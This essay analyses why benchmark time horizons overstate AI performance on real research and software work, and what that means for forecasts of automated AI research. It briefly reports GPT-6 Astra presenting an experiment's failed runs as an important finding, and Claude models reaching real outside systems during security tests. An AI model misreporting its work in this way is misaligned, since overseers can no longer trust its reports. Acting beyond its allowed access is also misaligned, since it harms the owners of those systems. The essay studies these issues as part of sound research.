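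The staff's low opinion of the designs is unlikely to come from being easily fooled. In the study where experts carried out research ideas from AI and from people, reviewers overrated the AI ideas until they saw the finished work. METR's staff also judged the designs without seeing the results of running them, so if they made the same mistake, the designs were even weaker than their scores suggest.

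### Grading philosophical arguments

Models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. Unlike designing an evaluation, this task requires a model to recognize good work without producing any. AI research needs both abilities. Someone managing a thousand AI agents has to decide which of their results to trust, and a model that could do this well would save them a lot of time.

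Philosophy suits such a test because a model can't run an argument to see whether it works. But for the same reason, the standard of comparison has to come from people in some way, and people disagree about arguments.

That disagreement limits how well even a perfect judge could score. Suppose each person's score is the argument's true quality plus random error, and two people's scores correlate at 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The scores of a judge who knew every argument's true quality would then correlate at only about 0.71 with any one person's. A model that correlated at 0.5 with one person's scores would be as good as a typical person, though 0.5 might look poor. Averaging several people's scores gives a better standard, because their random errors partly cancel.

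Averaging the graders' judgments doesn't remove preferences they all share. If they all studied in the same philosophical tradition, they may prefer the same style of argument for reasons unrelated to quality. A person from that tradition would agree with them more than a model that judged the arguments equally well but had different preferences.

Graders can agree well when they know the work, as METR's maintainers did when they graded AI changes to their own software. Graders would probably disagree more about philosophy than about code, so a small gap between models and people on this task would be less informative than a large one.

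### Why feedback might matter

Newsroom America links the gap to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use for judgment tasks.

People take far longer than programs to grade work. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a million graded attempts. A program that needs two seconds for each would finish in 23 days on one computer, or in less than an hour on a thousand. METR's maintainers needed about three and a half minutes to assess a code change. At that speed, a million assessments would take one person about 29 working years. If assessing the design of an evaluation takes an hour, a million would take 500 working years, and the graders still wouldn't know which designs work in practice.

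Cotra used the concept of horizon length to describe the problem of slow feedback in 2020. In programming, developers have avoided much of the wait by training models on shorter tasks, and they could try the same for judgment. They could also train one model to imitate human graders and use it to grade another, but the second model might then learn what graders like instead of what works.

The results in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fit this explanation. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

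But progress didn't accelerate on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks that a program scores. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind, in which the model has no external tools. If so, progress on checkable tasks speeds up only when developers train models on something similar, and some of what looks like weak judgment may be lack of practice. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

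If models are weak at judgment because developers haven't yet tried hard to train it, the gap could close quickly once they do. More effort will help much less if the cause is that nobody can tell good judgment from bad soon enough to train on it.

### How far two tasks can go

The evaluation and philosophy tasks are too few to support a general claim about judgment. Grading an argument about free will has little in common with deciding whom to hire or when to abandon an experiment, and models may be much better at some kinds of judgment than at others, just as their ability varies across other kinds of work.

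These results agree with other evidence. METR found in earlier work that AI agents did substantially worse when people graded the whole result than when a program scored it. A program may check only that some code runs, while a colleague also has to read and maintain it. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's easily checked ones. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that scores on checkable tasks overstate how well models do open-ended work, though the size of the gap is unclear.

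Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that understanding the gap would take much more work. Understanding it has become more pressing because AI may already be roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to press accounts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from that report.

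### Whether the gap is closing

On the evaluation-design task, METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but presumably the bar is lower than METR's standard for work it would use.

So models have improved at this task, from "clearly below" to "borderline above", but these labels don't measure how fast. Nobody can say whether that advance is larger or smaller than the roughly eightfold growth in the time horizon over about the same year. The results also don't establish Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly at work that nobody can easily check. Models can be far behind in one kind of work and still improve just as fast there, as they did in computer use.

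METR's Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends for such work to remain difficult to establish. He told MIT Technology Review that judgment tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR can give each new model the same evaluation-design task, but its staff would have to apply the same standard every year. That may be hard, because what counts as a useful evaluation changes as models get better. An evaluation that would have helped METR in 2025 could be too easy for 2026 models.

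## Task lengths measured on real work

AI companies can also measure task length on work they need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out two days before METR's update, covers tasks that the company's own researchers handed to AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human help:

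| Estimated human completion time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI measured the difficulty of these tasks by estimating how long a person would need, without timing anyone. It had explained the method in a September report with the same main title. An AI agent classified past tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. This probably raises the success rates, because it is hardest to tell whether an agent succeeded when the assignment was vague. The November figures come from an updated version of the method.

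Requiring agents to work without help lowers the success rates. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who saves five hours by spending two minutes correcting an agent would probably be pleased, but the task would not count as a success in the November figures.

### What people choose to delegate

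OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. Such a change can raise the agents' success rate even if the agents haven't improved. For example, if agents complete 23 of 100 tasks, and researchers learn to recognize 50 of the 77 failures in advance and keep those tasks for themselves, the agents will complete 23 of the remaining 50, or 46%. That is an extreme case, but researchers probably do learn to avoid assigning some tasks that agents would fail.

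People also give agents more ambitious tasks over time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They found a nearly tenfold increase during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. OpenAI's researchers may likewise have started giving agents harder tasks of the same length. If so, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement.

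Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The two kinds of task may differ in length, but that is unlikely to explain the threefold difference in success. Between OpenAI's two bands, doubling the human time multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.6. At that rate, the coding tasks would have to take people about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks to explain the gap, for instance 20 hours instead of 30 minutes. Someone who knew only that a task would take a person three hours would put an agent's chance of success at 46%, which could be far too low for monitoring and far too high for coding.

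Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so an eight-hour task counts as much as 16 half-hour ones. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings come from Claude, which may overrate its own work.

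### Ramez Naam's comparison

The longest tasks in OpenAI's table take a person one working day, while METR's tests suggested that the best models could do tasks that take a week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap at an 80% success rate. He found that time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. For AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, the ratios were 111 and 114.

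The extrapolation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Models that have both an ECI score and a METR time horizon show how the two rise together, which makes it possible to estimate a time horizon from the ECI score of a model METR hasn't measured. For the 33-fold and 41-fold figures, Naam compared each company's internal results with the estimate for the same model.

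Naam also estimated a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google's, about 9 minutes. The matched estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as these internal time horizons, or between 6 and 7 hours.

Twelve minutes may seem very short for agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. But a curve of the kind METR uses, fitted through the middle of OpenAI's two bands, gives a similar answer:

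| Time horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. The table is some evidence for this at 80% success, where the time horizon hardly changed in seven months. At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks is about 18 times the October figure, which is a large gap but roughly half the one Naam found.

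The 50% row is more reliable than the 80% row, because neither band had a success rate near 80%. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% time horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16. The worse results would have raised the estimate by making the curve steeper.

### Three objections

Naam discusses three objections, including that ECI may be the wrong index. That objection matters little for the 33-fold figure, because METR's own results imply a similar one. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour time horizon implies about 80% success on eight-hour tasks, and eight hours is slightly more than Naam's matched estimates. The objection is stronger against the 133-fold figure, because 26.7 hours is more than three times the eight hours implied by METR's result.

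Naam used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Some critics suggest that Anthropic is far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google don't show what the best AI can do. But a lead for Anthropic can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than their own benchmark results predict. To close the gap, which is a factor of 33, Anthropic would also have to be about five doublings ahead, or a year and a half at METR's current rate. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on ECI in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

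The objection that some tasks are impossible is harder to dismiss. METR removes broken tasks from its set, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate were impossible. To succeed at 80% overall, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others. On a curve as steep as METR's, that would make the 80% time horizon about five times shorter and reduce a 33-fold gap to between six- and sevenfold. If 20% were impossible, an agent would have to complete every other task to reach 80%.

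If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the 50% time horizon would be only about a third shorter, so impossible tasks can't explain most of the 18-fold gap. Researchers could estimate how common such tasks are by giving people a random sample of the ones that agents failed. Naam's figures show that benchmark time horizons are a bad guide to how often delegation succeeds, but without that comparison they are weaker evidence of how far AI is behind a person who gets the same assignments.

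### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks based on its regular work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Graders scored the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

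A model can satisfy most of a rubric and still produce nothing that Epoch would accept unchanged, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that it completed 65% of the tasks or saved 65% of the work. If a task had ten requirements and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. It would need about a 93% chance on each to have an even chance of meeting them all. Real requirements are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

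One of the worst mistakes was an error of judgment by GPT-6 Astra. Assigned to run a small experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and the report had the right format would have passed this work. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. On a design task, Fable 5.1 crammed too much into its chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style to learn from.

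Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on ECI, an index built from benchmarks. Such an index can therefore miss a substantial difference on real work, and Anthropic may be further ahead there than ECI suggests. The models often relied on their first attempt at research tasks, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

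Epoch's choice of tasks makes the result look slightly worse than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove every task that AI learns to do, models will always fail the rest. The failures on the other tasks are still informative, because Epoch needs that work done too.

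### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review of the same software work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours.

Claude's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without changes. Of the four that passed, only one had a fault in its main function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each one, or a third of the time the whole task had taken.

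These tasks had clear instructions, and the projects' discussions were all public, so the agent didn't need private knowledge. Its success rate on the tests was about what we'd expect from METR's benchmark, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. The real tasks were therefore not much harder to program than the benchmark ones. The agent failed review mainly because its work lacked qualities that the tests didn't check. But METR had deliberately chosen tasks with many tests, and such tasks are probably clearer than most.

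METR (2026) followed this with a larger study, in which four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models. All these changes had passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by people, without knowing who had written each change. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. By this standard, even human work that had been merged would fall short of the 80% success rate that Naam used.

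METR therefore measured the models against the 68% rather than 100%. After this adjustment, the models' average success rate was still 24 percentage points lower under human review than on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. These time horizons are imprecise because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length, and METR couldn't tell whether progress was slower under human review.

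Part of the gap comes from how METR ran the comparison. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions and some feedback could fix many of the problems, such as code that ignores a project's conventions. The result means people who use an agent need to allow time for review and repair, but it doesn't show that models can't write acceptable code.

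### Developers with and without AI

An agent that often succeeds can still slow people down if repairing its work takes long enough. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

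The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. It actually increased their time by 19%. People can therefore be wrong about whether AI saved them time even when they have just done the work, which is a reason to distrust surveys about productivity.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer AI tools, using 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR doesn't trust either figure, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had chosen not to submit some tasks for this reason, and one avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

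A few missing tasks of this kind can hide most of the benefit. If a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one that it cuts from 20 hours to 2, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20. But if the developer withholds the long task, the trial measures no benefit. METR therefore considers its estimates probably a lower bound and believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

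Timing the tasks was also becoming less useful. Some developers started an agent and worked on something unrelated while they waited, which made it unclear how much time to attribute to each task. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote, so the recorded times didn't always cover equivalent work.

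### Where the gap comes from

One cause is missing context. METR's task lengths describe workers who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may describe researchers who know it well. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code changes, so a task that takes an experienced researcher 12 minutes might take a newcomer one to three and a half hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume that experience, the difference is large enough to explain much of Naam's gap, even if the models are equally capable. But missing context wasn't the main problem in the study of 18 open-source tasks, where the agent had access to all the information it needed.

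The code there failed on aspects of quality that automatic tests don't check. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this shortened the time horizon about sixfold. Combining that with a fivefold difference in context would give a factor of 30, close to Naam's 33. The match is partly luck, since the sixfold figure comes from an older model. The two causes also overlap, because a programmer who doesn't know a project's conventions is likely to write code that its maintainers reject.

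The effect of vague goals is less certain. Models did worse on METR's messier tasks, and those that Epoch tested struggled most with open-ended assignments. OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment, and METR's staff similarly criticized models' designs for evaluations. Nobody has estimated how much this changes the length of task that models can complete. The OpenAI researchers said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That suggests agents are starting to contribute at the stage where goals are least defined.

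Real work also requires more reliability than a 50% time horizon measures. How much more depends on how easily people can notice and repair a failure. A programmer can throw away a bad draft after a quick look, so an agent that succeeds half the time may be worth using. But when an agent monitors a training run, a missed fault can waste weeks of computing before anyone finds it. Agents succeed at 79% of such monitoring tasks, their best result in these figures, but a person still has to watch the run if most of the failures are missed faults.

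## Forecasts built on task length and which way the omissions push them

People who delegate work to AI need to know what it can do now. People preparing for dangerous AI need to know when it will be able to do much more. They can work out a date from a time horizon if they assume that it keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months to a threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present time horizon)

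GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026. A working month of 167 hours is about 4.2 times as long, or 2.06 doublings. At the 3.6-month doubling time from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models would reach a one-month time horizon about 7 months later, in spring 2027. At METR's long-run rate of seven months per doubling, they would take about 14 months, until late 2027. METR had forecast in its 2025 paper that models would reach this milestone in 2030, according to Kwa's January 2026 note for METR.

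The threshold is harder to justify than the arithmetic. Nobody knows whether a month or a working year is the task length that matters for danger, and choosing the year, which is 12 times as long, adds 13 months to the forecast at the faster rate. Kwa also pointed out that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that last months involve other people. METR has no tasks that could test whether a model with a three-year time horizon would need a manager's feedback along the way or could do the whole job alone.

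### What an error does to the date

If every measured time horizon is too long by the same factor, b, AI reaches the real threshold later than forecast by the doubling time × log₂(b). Naam found that benchmark time horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work. If that ratio stayed constant, it would add about 18 months, moving the one-month milestone from spring 2027 to autumn 2028. A 33-fold disagreement about what AI can do today may therefore change the estimate of when it becomes dangerous by only a year and a half.

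The same calculation puts other known corrections into months, using the 3.6-month doubling time:

| Correction | Factor | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own work instead of benchmarks | 33 | 18 months later |
| Maintainers' times instead of contractors' | 5 to 18 | 8 to 15 months later |
| Maintainers' review instead of automatic tests (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 6 | 9 months later |
| Counting people's failed attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 | 1 to 2 months earlier |

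These delays shouldn't be added together, because missing context and failed reviews may be much of the reason for the 33-fold gap.

An error that grows over time also changes the slope of the trend. The 50% time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks was about 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 and had doubled roughly every five months. At that rate it would reach a working month in about May 2029, but doubling every 3.6 months would bring that forward to August 2028. The five-month rate comes from only two dates, and researchers may have changed what they delegated in between, so the nine-month difference is uncertain.

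### Doublings that get easier or harder

The doubling time may not stay constant. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since a person who can keep a project going for a year can usually keep it going for two. If so, the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that put recent growth at about tenfold a year, argued that a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 was more likely. It added that AI might speed up research enough to prevent one.

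Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference, but only after several doublings. This table starts from 40 hours with a first doubling of 3.6 months:

| Each doubling takes | Months to one working month | Months to ten working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 7.0 | 22 |
| The same time | 7.4 | 32 |
| 10% more time than the last | 7.8 | 49 |

In the top row, the time horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, because the ever-shorter doublings add up to a finite time. After two doublings, though, the three cases are less than a month apart, and METR's measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish them at that stage. Anyone forecasting far beyond the data therefore has to guess which row is right.

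### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

This guess strongly influenced a well-known forecast. Kokotajlo, who had predicted accelerating growth in his 2023 exchange with Ngo, went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

The group's later AI Futures Model forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, which it defines as AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation such a system would need. Witkin quotes the group calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But one of the model's 33 parameters, the doubling difficulty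 growth factor, controls whether doublings get easier or harder, and according to Kwa, changing it can move the forecast from 2028 to 2050.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. It moved partly because of METR's new task set and the results of newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

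In August the group gave time horizons less weight. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the ratio of people's working speed with AI to their speed without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they subtracted 1 and assumed the remainder doubles at regular intervals.

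Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, with the uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, as in the full model, adds less than four months. By contrast, raising a time-horizon threshold from one month to ten years adds about two years.

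Uplift is harder to measure, however. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. But the first survey covered heavy users of the company's coding agent, and METR's trial of experienced developers had shown how badly people can misjudge their own uplift. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly because colleagues he trusts thought growth was slower. A third method, which extrapolated AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date. The AI Futures Project found the agreement encouraging but acknowledged that its members might have chosen their estimates to fit what they already believed.

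Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their group's scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. AI 2027 had allowed 21 months from publication to an automated coder. At 75% of the predicted pace, reaching that milestone would take 28 months, until about August 2027.

In November, METR reported that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only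 a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

They reached the new date in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up, the median was February 2027. These methods aren't independent, since most rely on data from the same company. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors.

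### A forecast without time horizons

Kwa had tried to avoid the troublesome parameter in February with a model that leaves time horizons out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes it. The model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f. Kwa assumed that people remain the bottleneck on everything else, so the speed-up from automation is:

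speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

If AI does half the work, research labor becomes twice as productive. At 90% it becomes ten times as productive, and at 99% a hundred times.

The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective computation grows. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation requires multiplying effective computation by between 4.5 and 67. Going from 50% to 99% takes about 4.6 such steps, so effective computation must grow between about a thousandfold and 240 millionfold. Kwa estimated that it was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026. If that rate stayed constant, thousandfold growth would take under three years and 240-millionfold growth about seven and a half. The full model also includes a speed-up from automation and an eventual slowdown in hardware.

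Its median date for 99% automation is 2032, several years later than the AI Futures group's latest forecast. Kwa chose deliberately cautious assumptions, including that AI never quite automates everything. He doubted that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers later than 2036 unless progress stalled or people slowed it down. The model still needs an estimate of how much real work each improvement in AI automates. Time horizons were one way to get that estimate, and without them it has to come from surveys, trials and judgment.

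### Cotra's forecast and correction

Cotra's 2020 report started from the computation needed for training instead of extrapolating benchmarks. For 2026, she made a short-range forecast from METR's trend. The best time horizon was about five hours at the start of the year. Doubling a little less than twice a year would have brought it to somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, which implies a doubling time of a little over five months.

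Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Cotra then wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast was already much too conservative. She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it, which implies a doubling time of about three months. If the best time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours in September, it would be about 75 hours at the end of December. So her revised forecast was closer than the original, but perhaps slightly too high.

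Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. Full automation would require research judgment and creativity that AI seemed to lack, but she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out.

### Omissions that make the date too early

A danger that requires several abilities arrives only when AI has all of them. Suppose software skill reaches the necessary level in spring 2027 and judgment reaches it in 2029. A forecast from METR's chart would then be about two years too early for a danger that needs both, but right for one that needs only software skill.

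Judgment could cause the longest delay because nobody has a reliable trend to extrapolate for it. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. The tasks were verifiable, so they don't show whether a model can choose well when the result takes months to appear.

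Missing context also makes forecasts too early, but a developer can reduce this error by giving its agents years of internal messages, old experiments and code reviews. The 8-to-15-month delay in the table is therefore too long for AI research inside a company that keeps good records. An attacker's agent starts without equivalent records about its target, though it may find some after breaking in.

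The need to intervene delays events more than it delays abilities, because even a well-planned experiment takes as long as the process it studies. AI research is delayed less than agriculture because most of its experiments run on computers. Even so, large training runs take weeks, and computing power limits how many experiments a company can run at once.

A 50% success rate can also be too low a standard. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. If each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, as it does on METR's software tasks, a model's 98% time horizon is about 100 times shorter than its 50% one. Astra's would be 24 minutes, and the 98% horizon would reach a given length two years later than the 50% horizon. The fitted curve is unreliable that far from 50%, so the two-year delay is only a rough estimate.

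### Omissions that make the date too late

A benchmark that times people must leave out open problems, and AI solved many of them in 2026. A forecaster who looked only at time horizons of hours or days would have expected such results much later. A danger that depends on a new idea, such as a previously unknown way to attack common software, could also arrive much earlier than such a forecaster would expect if success is easy to check.

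Parallel search makes the problem worse because METR's figure is the success rate of a single attempt, while an attacker may be able to make many attempts and use whichever one works. If attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 14 will succeed about half the time. On METR's curve, tasks with a 5% success rate are about 32 times as long as those with a 50% rate. Fourteen attempts would therefore bring a threshold forward by 18 months, enough to cancel Naam's 33-fold gap.

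Real attempts are much less independent than this, since a model's repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way. The attacker also has to recognize success and be able to try again after failing. An attacker looking for a flaw in downloaded software can fail a thousand times in private, but may get only one chance to deceive a bank employee.

The time horizon depends partly on how easily people can check the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its forecast at 90% reliability is only hours or days. METR's tasks are less precisely specified than these, so its chart may be years behind for easily checked work and too optimistic for work that is harder to check.

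A long threshold may also be unnecessary because, as Cotra pointed out, people can often split long projects into parts. If AI agents could dependably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a large project by dividing it and assigning the parts to others. The relevant threshold would then be one doubling beyond Astra, though with much higher reliability. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

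Public measurements lag by however long companies keep new models unreleased. METR's November update covers public models. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced it on April 7, six weeks later. That is nearly half the time task length takes to double. The lag will grow if companies hold back their most dangerous models for longer.

METR's omission of people's failed attempts is a minor problem compared with these, since correcting it brings the forecast date forward by only a month or two.

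### What each threat requires

How much these omissions matter depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer system suits AI well, because the attacker knows at once whether it worked and can usually try again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

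The released version of that model had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and perhaps less than 8. Anyone who assumed that unauthorized break-ins would require a one-month time horizon would have expected them in 2027 or later. The break-ins were isolated, and Anthropic found no others as serious when it searched 481 million transcripts. A long campaign against well-defended targets would require more skill, and the attacker would have to decide what to do with the access.

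Automating AI research takes more judgment, since someone has to choose which experiments get scarce computing power. But AI doesn't have to supply all of that judgment at first, because a few people can set the direction while thousands of agents write the code, run the tests and summarize the results. Research can therefore speed up long before AI can replace researchers, so a forecast date may be too early for full automation but too late for a large speed-up.

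Dangers that involve physical work, such as making a biological weapon, depend most on what METR's software tasks leave out. An AI system that could plan the work would still need someone with materials and a laboratory, and would have to wait for results. A time horizon on software tasks is therefore very weak evidence that these dangers are either near or far off.

### METR's study at Anthropic

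Forecasters can check some of this by measuring how much AI speeds up research now. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined the company's data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

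METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their model, which relied partly on METR's time horizons, seems to have underestimated how quickly the speed-up would grow.

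People's own productivity must have risen by much more than 1.7 times, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI capability grows through both better methods and more computing power, so doubling the overall rate requires finding better methods two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labor and experiments. If both matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so that speedup requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raised this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12.

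If a tenfold speed-up is right, Kwa's formula implies that AI has taken over about 90% of the research work people used to do. Judgment must then have filled less than a tenth of researchers' time, or AI must already help with it. Either way, poor judgment is less likely to block a large speed-up, though it could still prevent full automation.

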